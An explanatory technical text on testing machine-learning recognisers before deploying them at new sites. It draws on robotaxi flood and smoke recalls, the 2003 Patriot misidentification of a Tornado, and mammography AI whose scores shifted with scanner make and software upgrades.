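Snow appears in two rows because it causes two problems. Falling snow hides pedestrians and can cause camera errors, but a service can pause until it stops. Snow on the ground changes the background behind every pedestrian for about a quarter of the year. Excluding it would leave the city without the service for most of the winter, so the developer has to collect data on it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, launched in Denver in September 2026. Two months later it was still testing its cars in snow and other winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

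If sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new city as in the earlier example, the difference in the last row alone lowers the share of detections that are correct from 67% to 36%. The differences in the rows above give reason to doubt that they will stay the same.

A table with one row per attribute doesn't show which combinations of values are missing from the data. If the developer already has images of dry streets at night and collects images of snowy streets only by day, the table will show both snow and night as covered, although nobody has tested the detector on snow at night. Ten attributes with three values each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, too many to test one by one. But they contain only 405 pairs of values, so a team can at least check that its data include every pair that occurs at the new site.

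### When the list misses what the model responds to

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object to relying on lists of this kind. They argue that designers and operators of conventional equipment understand its environment in much the same way, so an operator can notice when the equipment has left that environment. A machine-learning component has no such understanding. It processes arrays of numbers, and the inputs it handles well need not match any set of conditions people would describe with words like "urban", "dry" or "foggy". Conditions that are hard for a human driver, such as rain, may be easy for the model, and vice versa. Tightening the description or testing more unusual cases might fill some gaps, but the mismatch would remain and the extra work could create false confidence.

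In one of their examples, YOLOv5, the family of networks SMIRK uses, labelled street art on a building as a bus. Another is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an experimental self-driving car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The system kept changing its classification of her and lost track of her path each time. A description that listed both pedestrians and cyclists would have seemed to include her.

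Ryan and McDermid would keep the human description of the domain for designing the system, then probe the trained model to find its actual domain. Engineers would use the gaps between the two to choose safeguards. They would retrain only if a gap posed a severe risk and no other safeguard worked better, because retraining can move the boundary again and force them to redo the safety analysis. Ryan and McDermid's position paper reports no experiments, and they are unsure how feasible the approach is.

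Experiments by other teams support the objection. A conventional comparison of Karlsruhe and Phoenix would have covered roads, weather and traffic, but probably not the length of parked cars, even though differences in length caused most of the German-trained detector's loss of accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of one classifier are stronger evidence. A person would have described the domain of every copy identically, but the copies differed in accuracy on pixelated images, so one description cannot be accurate for all 50.

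The most direct reply is to measure the domain instead of describing it. Sun (2022), in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, sets out a way to do this. An engineer first turns the environment into adjustable quantities, such as the height of the sun and the density of fog, and states what counts as safe performance. The engineer then runs the system under many settings and records where it meets the requirement. Write *z* for one setting, *A*(*c*, *z*) for the accuracy of configuration *c* under it, and *a* for the lowest acceptable accuracy. The measured domain is then

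*D*(*c*) = all settings *z* for which *A*(*c*, *z*) ≥ *a*.

Sun tried the idea on two driving models in a simulator, one that maps the camera image directly to a driving action and one that first estimates explicit facts about the scene. The conditions were daylight, sunset and night, with light, medium and heavy cloud, rain and fog. In separate tests on traffic signs, Sun increased darkness, rain and haze in five steps. The loss of accuracy depended on both the type of disturbance and its strength, so a description that records only whether it is raining would leave out relevant information.

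This answers only part of the objection. The boundary now comes from the model's behaviour, but a person still chose to vary fog, rain and darkness. A test that varied only these would have missed the car-length problem. Simulator results also depend on how closely simulated fog resembles real fog.

Engineers can also measure coverage without naming any conditions. They pass the training images and a sample from the new site through the network, then measure how far each new image's internal features are from those of the nearest training image. Suppose that only 1% of fresh images from the old site lie beyond a certain distance, but 20% of those from the snowy city do. The training data then cover the new city poorly, regardless of what the table shows, and engineers can inspect the distant images to see what they have in common. The method needs no labels, so a team can use it before the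 first paid trip.

Distance doesn't measure error, though. A network may handle an unusual image well and fail on one that looks familiar. The comparison also can't reveal a difference between two cities that the network's features discard, or a difference in their labelling rules. A short distance is therefore weak evidence of safety, but a long one is a good reason to investigate.

The team needs both the table and the measurements. Measurements can add rows that nobody thought of and show that a row marked "covered" deserves a lower mark. But the team can't measure a recogniser's accuracy in snow if it has never processed an image of snow, so someone has to know that it snows in the new domain. People also need named conditions to enforce a limit, since a dispatcher can keep cars off the road in heavy snow but can't act on a region of feature space. If the table and the measurements disagree,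 the team should trust a measured failure over the table.

### A domain drawn too widely

Adding conditions to a recogniser's domain can cause harm. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, ZG710, returning from a mission over Iraq. Both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died.

The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It used programmed criteria about an object's flight and the lack of a reply to an electronic identification signal. According to the British accident summary, quoted by The Register, the criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began descending towards its base. The board of inquiry concluded that the criteria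 should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

In terms of sensitivity and specificity, the board's point is that each extra type of missile adds combinations of speed, height and descent that count as hostile. This raises sensitivity to missiles an enemy might have, but lowers specificity for friendly aircraft that fly in a similar way. If the enemy doesn't have those missiles, the battery loses specificity without any benefit.

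The apparent scarcity of hostile anti-radiation missiles in the region made this trade-off worse. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of the Patriot, told The Register that the only anti-radiation missile there was the American HARM. If he was right, an alarm for a hostile one would almost certainly have been false. Narrow criteria also carry a risk, because a battery could miss a weapon that intelligence officers didn't know about. The Cove, an Australian Army website that analysed the case, therefore recommends revising the criteria constantly as knowledge of the threat changes.

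The broad criteria were one of several contributory factors:

- **Identification equipment.** The board concluded that the Tornado's encrypted identification system had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit would not have displayed. A reply from it would have prevented the engagement. The Cove adds that the battery's crew had no codes loaded for a second, unencrypted identification mode.
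- **Rules of engagement.** The crew followed the rules for self-defence against anti-radiation missiles. The board found these rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft after a wrong classification.
- **Doctrine and training.** The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats more than Iraqi ones, and gave little attention to false alarms. They had about one minute to decide, and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.
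- **Communications.** The battery was operating on its own because its communications suite was still in transit from the United States, as Flight International (2004) reported. The crew could reach headquarters only by voice radio through a neighbouring battery, according to The Cove. A full link might have told them that the Tornado was one of a pair, and that the other aircraft's identification system was working.

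US Central Command gave a shorter explanation. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported Central Command's finding that a transponder failure had led to the misidentification and that the crew had not been negligent. The two accounts are compatible, but someone relying only on the American one would fix the transponder without changing the criteria.

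Postol doubted even the transponder failure. By his reading of the British report, the battery's data recorder was not running, so nobody could confirm what the operators saw or whether they had interrogated the aircraft properly. He also asked how software could mistake a subsonic Tornado for a missile that flies at twice the speed of sound. Broad criteria may be part of the answer, but the question remained open because there was no recorded data.

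A gap analysis before the war would have covered most of these factors. It would have compared missiles worldwide with Iraqi ones, a connected battery with an isolated one, and the generic threats used in crew training with the airspace the crews were about to defend, which was full of friendly aircraft.

### Floodwater and smoke

Two recalls of American robotaxis in 2026 concerned hazards that the companies had not excluded well enough. The filings are public because manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

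On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported that the flood swept it into a creek in San Antonio. Another Waymo had become stranded in floodwater there earlier that month, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

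The car detected the water, so a better detector would not have prevented this accident. The failure was in the step from detection to action, because on faster roads the software could respond to a possible flood by slowing without stopping. A team that marked "standing water" as covered because the sensors detect it would have missed this problem. Before marking it as covered, the team would need to test the whole chain from detection to the car's response.

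Waymo had no software repair ready, so on the day of the accident it narrowed the approved operating domain to exclude conditions with an elevated risk of meeting a flood on a faster road. It enforced the exclusion through weather-related controls on the service and changes to the cars' maps, applying both to every affected vehicle at once. Because maps are part of the configuration, narrowing the domain also changed the configuration. NHTSA did not treat this as the final repair. It noted in its acknowledgement that Waymo had not yet supplied a remedy, and it required an amended report. Waymo later took a similar step in a recall over construction zones, when it restricted freeway driving.

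On 20 June, an empty vehicle operated by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. Emergency crews had not put out cones. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations. Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles that ran the software. Nobody was hurt, and the company found no other event of this kind.

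It is unclear from the wording whether the recogniser missed the smoke or the software detected it and reacted badly, and Zoox left the field for the cause blank. The company first limited where its vehicles drove. An NHTSA filing of 8 July mentions an interim measure to keep them away from active fires but does not explain how Zoox would learn where the fires were. Zoox released a software update on 15 July.

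Smoke matters beyond this one scene because it often means firefighters are working nearby. A week before Zoox announced the recall, the top US vehicle-safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

### Noticing the boundary in time

Waymo's exclusion failed on 20 May, exactly a month after the company introduced it, when an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in Atlanta during storms and got stuck. Waymo told reporters that the National Weather Service, whose alerts it uses to plan operations, had not yet issued a flash flood alert. The company's other internal triggers had not taken effect either, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. A journalist riding in a Waymo in the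 city got stuck three times, and her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

The company halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had already been without service since late April. Stopping service across a city is a much less precise exclusion than avoiding certain roads in certain weather, but it doesn't require knowing which roads are flooded.

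An exclusion works only if there is time to act on it. Let *t*₁ be the time needed to notice that conditions have crossed the boundary, *t*₂ the time needed to get the cars to safety, and *T* the time until the hazard reaches them. The exclusion protects if

*t*₁ + *t*₂ < *T*.

In Atlanta, the flood arrived before the alert, so *t*₁ alone was longer than *T*. A burst water main would be worse, because it can flood a street on a dry day and no weather alert would follow.

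Early warning is not enough either. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reported that when a storm hit San Francisco on 18 November, Waymo had already tracked it for hours and reduced its fleet. At least five of its cars were still stranded on flooded streets, according to the mayor, and the company suspended service only after 11 a.m. It was more cautious the following week, stopping service at 4 a.m. on the Monday because storms were forecast.

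Such caution can disrupt traffic. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that in early May a Waymo in Austin blocked a street because of water on the road, while witnesses said human drivers in the next lane passed without trouble. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, called the May shutdown responsible in the short term, but told Transport Topics that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does.

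The Zoox case raises a harder problem, because a recogniser that can't reliably detect smoke can't be relied on to report when the vehicle has entered it. The boundary check needs another source, such as a fire department's dispatch data, a separate monitor for unfamiliar images or a person watching the video. The Tornado's crew lacked such a source. They checked the switches of their identification system at the proper times, but a power failure might not have shown in the cockpit, so they had no way to know that the system had stopped protecting them.

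For the snowy city, the entry "exclude falling snow" is therefore incomplete. The developer still has to specify how heavy the snow must be for the exclusion to apply, who or what measures it where the cars are, how quickly the cars can stop somewhere safe, and what happens if the measurement fails. If there is no way to know that it is snowing on a particular street, cars will drive in snow there despite the exclusion, so the developer needs evidence that the detector works in falling snow.

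## Testing on site before the system is relied on

A gap analysis shows which conditions need a test, but only data from the site can show how accurate the recogniser is there. On-site testing has four steps:

1. Run the recogniser on stored local data with known correct answers.
2. Set the operating threshold for the site and, if necessary, for each sensor.
3. Run the recogniser on live data without letting its output affect any decision.
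4. Decide whether to use the system, restrict it or refuse it.

The best-documented examples come from breast screening. Programmes X-ray thousands of women without symptoms, keep the images and learn over the following years which women had cancer. In many countries two readers check each mammogram, so one proposed use of AI is to replace the second reader.

Published averages are a poor substitute for a local test. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies covering 1.2 million examinations and found an average AUC of 0.890. The 95% prediction interval, the range likely to contain the result of another study, was 0.731 to 0.960. The studies tested different products, so differences between sites don't account for all of this variation. But a hospital can't tell from the average whether its own result will be near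 the top or bottom of the range.

### Stored data with known answers

A retrospective test should use the exact configuration that the site plans to install, on a consecutive or random sample of the site's own cases. It shows early on whether the system can process the site's data at all. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) began with 28,016 examinations from a Swiss screening programme. The study had to exclude 4,256 because one site's machine was incompatible with the AI until September 2023. The AI failed to process another 485, for reasons that included incomplete images.

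A screening system's measured sensitivity depends heavily on how long testers wait for cancers to appear. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 women from five services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The AI's sensitivity was 91.3% when the team counted only the cancers found at the original screening. When they counted every cancer found within 39 months, it was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible at the original screening, so the AI didn't necessarily miss almost half of the visible ones. If one supplier reports a sensitivity of 91% and another reports 54%, the difference may come from which cancers each counted.

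Stored data are also incomplete, because doctors did further tests only on the women whom human readers called back. If the AI flags a cancer that the readers missed and that doesn't appear in the records later, the test counts a correct detection as a false alarm. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023), a study of 275,900 mammograms, points out that this makes the AI look worse than it is.

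Recorded drives are limited in a different way, because they follow the path that the human driver took. A developer can run the pedestrian detector on video from the snowy city and count the people it misses, but if the software would have braked two seconds earlier, every later frame would have been different. Stored data of any kind also show the site as it was when they were collected, and the site may have replaced its cameras since then.

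### How many targets a test needs

Suppose a recogniser misses a share *p* of all targets, and a test includes *n* independent targets. The probability that the test finds no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* for which this probability is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

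*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A test with no misses among 300 targets therefore supports the claim that the miss rate is below 1%. The services that Kelly and colleagues studied found about 8 cancers per 1,000 women screened, so 300 cancers would take about 37,500 screenings. Two of the five services screened fewer than 30,000 women a year. Even a single miss makes the same claim much more expensive to support:

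| Misses in the test | Targets needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Screenings at 8 cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 37,500 |
| 1 | 475 | about 59,000 |
| 2 | 630 | about 79,000 |

The team has to fix the number of targets in advance. If it tests 300, finds one miss and keeps adding targets until the system passes, the chance of accepting a bad system rises above 5%.

The arithmetic assumes that the targets are independent and come from the operating domain. Three hundred video frames of the same pedestrian are closer to one target than to 300. The bound also applies only to the mix of targets the team tested. To make the claim separately for each of three scanner models, the team would need 300 cancers from each, which would take 112,500 screenings in total.

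In mammography a 1% limit is unrealistic, since neither the AI systems described here nor human readers come close to it. Teams usually test instead whether the AI is worse than the current readers by more than an agreed margin. For a margin of five percentage points, Kelly and colleagues estimate that each subgroup of patients needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, which they equate with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At 8 cancers per 1,000 examinations, finding that many would take 18,750 to 25,000 examinations, so a team should plan by the number of cancers, not examinations.

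A hospital can reach the number of cancers it needs for the test sooner by adding known cases from its archive. This enriched sample gives a usable estimate of sensitivity if the added cancers are typical. It can't directly show how many women the AI would call back or how many of its alarms would be correct, because both depend on how common cancer is among the women screened.

False alarms are easier to study because non-targets are plentiful. The Patriot crews in Kuwait had no hostile anti-radiation missiles to test with, but friendly aircraft flew past them constantly. If 300 independent friendly flights had produced no false alarms, that would have been evidence that the rate was below 1% per flight. But at 500 flights a day, a 1% rate would still mean five false alarms a day, so the test would have needed far more flights.

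### One threshold for three machines

Blum and colleagues show what can happen when a site uses the same threshold for different equipment. They ran a commercial product, iCAD's ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine at six Swiss sites. The software gives each examination a score of up to 100, with higher scores indicating greater confidence that cancer is present.

The team chose the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Across all the machines, that threshold was 23. They then repeated the calculation for each machine separately.

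| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 |
| Median score, all examinations | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Sensitivity with a threshold of 23 | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Specificity with a threshold of 23 | 76.9% | 95.4% | 77.6% |
| Device-specific threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Sensitivity with that threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
| Specificity with that threshold | 87.6% | 92.0% | 83.1% |

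The AI gave lower scores to Philips images whether or not the woman had cancer. The median score for cancers found at screening was 28 on Philips machines, 75 on Siemens and 74 on GE. A threshold of 23 was therefore far too high for Philips. Over half of the examinations came from Siemens machines, so the problem was less visible in the overall figures.

Lowering the Philips threshold to 16 raised the number of cancers detected from 23 to 27 out of 35, but also produced about 190 more false alarms. The radiologists had found 33 of the same 35 cancers without AI. Blum and colleagues judged the AI's performance on this machine poor even with its own threshold.

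The evidence for the shift in scores is strong, because it comes from thousands of images and the difference remained after the team adjusted for age, breast density and other characteristics of the women. The evidence that the AI still does worse on Philips images once the threshold is right is less certain, because it comes from 35 cancers. The 95% confidence interval for the 77.1% runs from 59.9% to 89.6% and overlaps widely with the Siemens interval of 78.2% to 94.3%.

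Blum and colleagues also chose their thresholds and measured performance on the same cases, which tends to overstate performance. A fairer method would choose the threshold on one part of the data and measure performance on the rest, but the team acknowledged that their sample was too small for this. Splitting the Philips cases in half would have left only 17 or 18 cancers in each part.

The Youden index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. Among these women there were about 173 without cancer for each one with cancer, so the index treats one missed cancer as equal to 173 false alarms. That ratio is a value judgement. A screening programme may think it too high or too low, and should choose the ratio deliberately.

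The cause of the low scores is unknown. An iCAD executive told the team that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, though the company has published no details. The AI may therefore have had little training on Philips images. Differences in how the machines process images could also be responsible.

Device-specific thresholds aren't always necessary. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* tested another product with thresholds fixed before the study. On three makes of machine in Britain, its sensitivity was between 76.9% and 79.9%, and its specificity between 89.2% and 89.9%. A buyer can check whether its own product needs device-specific thresholds by plotting the scores from each machine separately. This requires no labels and would have exposed the Philips problem within days.

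### Running silently on live data

A silent trial runs the recogniser on live data without letting its output affect any decision. Developers of self-driving cars call this shadow mode. Kelly and colleagues ran a silent trial with 9,266 women at 12 sites of two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24, using thresholds they had set on historical data from about 2016.

After about two weeks, they found that the AI would have called back far more women than the first human reader did. They raised the threshold at both services and continued.

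| Call-back rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the AI's call-back rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's. After the change, Service 1 narrowly met this target, but at Service 2 the AI's rate was still 5.3 points above the first reader's.

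The AI could still tell cancers from healthy breasts as well as before. Its AUC was 0.98 in both the silent trial and the retrospective data from the same services, when the team used a similar follow-up period. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the call-back rate depends on how many scores exceed a fixed threshold. For example, if four healthy women score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and a woman with cancer scores 0.60, a threshold of 0.45 calls back only the woman with cancer. If a new scanner adds 0.20 to every score, the order stays the same and the AUC is still 1. But the healthy women now score 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, so the old threshold calls back two of them. Raising the threshold to 0.65 restores the earlier result.

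Any change that raises or lowers scores while keeping their order does not alter the AUC, and a new threshold can correct for it. If the order gets worse, no threshold can restore the old combination of sensitivity and specificity. Local test results should therefore include both the AUC and the sensitivity and specificity at the operating threshold.

Equipment changed in the years between the data used to set the threshold and the trial, which probably explains part of the increase. In the retrospective data, the AI called back 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic scanner and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model. The human readers had also become more specific by the time of the trial, and the mix of patients was different. The trial could not separate the effects of these changes.

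Two weeks were enough to reveal the problem because every screened woman adds information about the call-back rate. Service 2 screened 2,320 women before the change, which gives a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points around its 12.3% call-back rate. Sensitivity takes much longer to measure. The whole trial included only 73 women with cancer, all diagnosed within about three months of screening. Even if the AI had flagged all of them, the upper bound on its miss rate would have been about 4%, and that bound would apply only to cancers the usual process had found.

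The team therefore reset the threshold using the call-back rate as a stand-in for accuracy. This was a reasonable first correction, but a programme that matches the AI's call-back rate to the readers' still has to check how many cancers the new threshold misses, preferably on recent stored cases from the same scanners.

A silent trial also covers practical matters that can't be tested on stored data. The AI usually returned its result within 18 minutes of the screening, while the first human reading took about two days. About 15% of the women screened were not in the final sample. Many of these exclusions were cases the AI was not designed to read, such as women with breast implants or missing views, and they would still need a second human reader. The national screening software could not accept AI results automatically, and eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed still relied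 on paper to manage their work.

A silent trial doesn't show how people will respond to the system's output, because nobody acts on it. Blum and colleagues warn that a radiologist used to scores from one machine may wrongly dismiss a suspicious finding on another machine that produces lower scores. Similarly, when a car runs in shadow mode, the developer can record when the software would have braked, but not how the driver behind would have reacted. Testing these responses requires a further stage in which the output affects decisions, with close supervision and a quick way to stop.

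### Estimating accuracy without local labels

During a silent trial, images arrive long before the correct answers do. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from unlabelled images in the meantime.

The simplest is average thresholded confidence, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed. It has three steps:

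1. Measure accuracy on labelled data from the original domain. Suppose the model gets 900 of 1,000 images right.
2. Find the confidence level that 900 of those images exceed, say 0.70. This cut-off is separate from the operating threshold.
3. Count the new site's images that exceed 0.70. If 780 of 1,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

These estimates were off by an average of 2.7 percentage points on satellite images and 0.8 points on remakes of a large photograph collection. The average error rose to between 7 and 18 points when the new data contained unfamiliar sub-types of known classes.

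The method assumes that the share of low-confidence images equals the share of errors at the new site, as it did at the old one. Silent failures break this assumption. For the Air Force's missile recogniser, an accuracy estimate based on confidence would probably have been far too high.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every kind of shift. An invented example shows why. A classifier reports pneumonia whenever an X-ray is cloudy. At the old hospital, half of the patients have pneumonia, and X-rays are cloudy for 90% of them and 30% of the other patients. So 60% of all X-rays are cloudy, and the classifier is right 80% of the time.

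At a new hospital, only 42% of X-rays are cloudy. Pneumonia may be rarer there, at 20% of patients, but look the same on an X-ray, in which case the system's accuracy is 74%. Alternatively, the mix of X-rays may have changed, while a cloudy one still means pneumonia three times out of four and a clear one is as likely as before to mean no pneumonia. Accuracy is then 82%. The unlabelled images are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can show which accuracy is correct. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimation methods commonly assume the second case, in which the relation between image and label stays the same.

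The method in *Agreement-on-the-Line* uses several models instead of one. An engineer needs at least three neural networks for the full version, although saved copies from different stages of one training run can serve. The simpler version works as follows:

1. On data from the original domain, measure how often each pair of networks gives the same answer.
2. Measure the same thing on unlabelled images from the new site.
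3. Plot the second set of agreement rates against the first, on the stretched scale that Miller and colleagues used, and fit a line.
4. Use that line to convert each network's accuracy in the original domain into an estimate for the new site.

If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, whose inverse does the stretching, and *a* and *b* are the slope and intercept of the fitted line, the estimate is

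new accuracy = Φ(*a* × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + *b*).

For satellite images, the line had *a* = 0.954 and *b* = −0.121, so a network with 60% accuracy in its original domain would have an estimated accuracy of about 55% on the new data. A line fitted to the networks' actual accuracies gives about 53%.

This method assumes that agreement and accuracy follow the same line. Engineers can partly check this without labels, because if the agreement rates are widely scattered, there is no reliable line to use. On tumour slides from a new hospital, the line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement, compared with over 99% for the satellite images. The full method's average error on the tumour slides was 5.5 percentage points. The paper puts the error at 2 points or less where the line holds, although its results include one of 3.9. Even if the line is straight, the estimate can still be wrong if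 the new hospital labels images differently. A hospital that buys a closed product usually has only one model, so it would need the supplier's help to use the method.

Suitability filters give a verdict instead of an estimate. In *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025), the supplier uses labelled data from the original domain to train a small second model, which predicts the probability that the recogniser is right. Its inputs are signals such as the recogniser's highest confidence and the gap between its top two answers. The supplier averages this probability separately over the original test data and the new site's images. A statistical test then assumes that accuracy at the new site is lower than on the original test data by more than an agreed margin. If the data contradict that assumption strongly enough, the verdict is "suitable", and otherwise it is "inconclusive".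 This rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that the system is suitable, since a small sample can't easily pass.

In nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images, the filter never returned "suitable" when accuracy had fallen by more than three percentage points. But its guarantee holds only if the second model's probabilities are also accurate at the new site. Pouget and colleagues suggest checking this with a small labelled local sample. If the second model is accurate at the old site but estimates 88% at the new one, where the sample shows 80%, it overestimates accuracy there by eight points. With an allowed drop of five points, the new site's estimated accuracy would then have to be three points higher than the old site's to pass. This correction requires someone to label local images, which the method was meant to avoid. Pouget and colleagues also say that their filter doesn't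 handle label shift or address uses where the worst case matters more than the average.

All three methods estimate overall accuracy, which can be high even if a recogniser misses every rare target. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) extended confidence-based methods to sensitivity and other measures by calibrating the scores separately for each class. Across three image-classification tasks, this reduced the average error in estimated sensitivity from 20 to 15 percentage points, while the error for accuracy was about 6. An error of 15 points could hide much of the 25-point gap in sensitivity between the Philips and Siemens machines at the shared threshold.

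These estimates are therefore useful mainly as an early warning. A low estimate is a good reason to stop and label some images, starting with the slice (a defined subset of the data, such as one scanner model) where it is lowest. But a high estimate isn't enough to approve a system, because each method can miss a serious loss of accuracy when its assumption fails.

### Use, restrict or refuse

The team should write down its criteria before the retrospective test, including the lowest acceptable sensitivity, the highest acceptable call-back rate and the slices that must pass separately, so that it is not tempted to accept whatever the system achieves. At the end of the silent trial, Service 2 did not meet Kelly and colleagues' criterion for readiness. It could raise the threshold again and repeat the check. It could instead accept more call-backs if it had enough staff to review them, but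 it would need a reason for doing so other than the disappointing result.

Restricting a system's use makes sense when its failures are confined to conditions that staff can recognise. Blum and colleagues advise against using the AI on a particular machine if adjusting the threshold isn't enough. With device-specific thresholds, the AI would have flagged 27 cancers on the Philips machines, where radiologists found 33 at screening. On the other machines it would have flagged 84, and radiologists found 82. Excluding the Philips machines would therefore remove most of the apparent harm, and staff always know which machine they are using. The comparison does not justify replacing radiologists on the other machines, though, because the AI flagged more than 12% of the women there, while the radiologists called back about 3%.

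A hospital can also restrict what the AI can do. If two radiologists still read every mammogram before they see the AI's result, and the AI can only add women for review, its misses do no direct harm. The hospital then needs less evidence of the AI's sensitivity than it would if the AI replaced a reader, but it still has to check the extra workload and make sure the radiologists don't become less careful because they expect the AI to catch their mistakes.

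A site should refuse the system when the recogniser ranks local cases badly, when it fails in conditions that nobody can recognise in time, or when the site can't collect enough targets to support the role it plans for the system. In the last case the system may work well, but the site can't tell. A small clinic that finds 20 cancers a year would need 15 years to collect 300, and would probably have replaced its scanner and software long before then. It could pool its data with clinics that use the same configuration if their scores and patients are similar.

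## How a configuration change breaks a working recogniser

A recogniser that has worked well at a site for years can fail there after a change to its own configuration. Engineers tune each step in the chain to the output of the steps before it, so a change to an early step can make the settings of a later one wrong. SMIRK's operating threshold is an example, because the right value depends on everything upstream:

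*t*(*c*) = the lowest threshold at which configuration *c* gives at most one false alarm per 1,000 images.

A new camera or new weights would probably change *t*(*c*), but the number in the settings would stay at 0.448 until somebody recalculated it.

| Change point | Example | Who often makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or its firmware | New image processing in a mammography machine | Equipment manufacturer |
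| Calibration | A camera refitted after a windscreen repair | Garage or maintenance staff |
| Decoding and resizing | A different image library | Software engineers |
| Numerical precision | 8-bit arithmetic on a cheaper chip | Hardware engineers |
| Model weights | Retraining on more data | Machine-learning team |
| Threshold | A higher setting to reduce false alarms | Operator or management |
| Software that uses the output | A new rule for when a car moves off | Another software team |

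These people often work for different organisations, and some may not know that a recogniser depends on what they are changing.

### An upgrade to the mammography machines

A test in the Grampian region of Scotland measured the effect of a change at the start of the chain. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial AI system for breast screening, on stored mammograms from 55,916 screenings between 2016 and 2019, all taken on five machines of the same make and model. Mia's supplier, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had calibrated it on an older model from the same manufacturer, but nobody had evaluated it on the model used in Grampian.

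Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and the supplier's threshold was 0.1117. At that threshold, Mia would have called back 48.3% of the women in the 45,444 screenings kept for testing, compared with 5.4% for the first human reader. Mia still ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95 on the full dataset, so the main problem was the threshold.

The supplier used some of the local data to calculate a new threshold of 0.2938, which exposed a second problem. The call-back rate jumped on four of the machines, at different times. Technical details stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The AI's monthly call-back rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards, although nobody had changed the AI.

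The staggered dates make this strong evidence, because a change in the women attending would be unlikely to coincide with each machine's upgrade. The human readers' decisions also changed little, with the first reader's monthly call-back rate ranging from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrades and from 2.5% to 7.9% after them. The upgrade included several enhancements that may have altered the images, and the researchers did not establish which one raised the scores. They tested only one product at one screening centre, so other systems may react less, or in the opposite direction.

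Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. The thresholds reduced the call-back rate on the test data to 13.0%, still above the 9% that British screening standards allow for two human readers. The AI would have called back 5,896 women instead of 21,929, but it would have flagged only 277 instead of 298 of the 303 cancers found at screening. That is about 760 fewer call-backs for each cancer no longer flagged.

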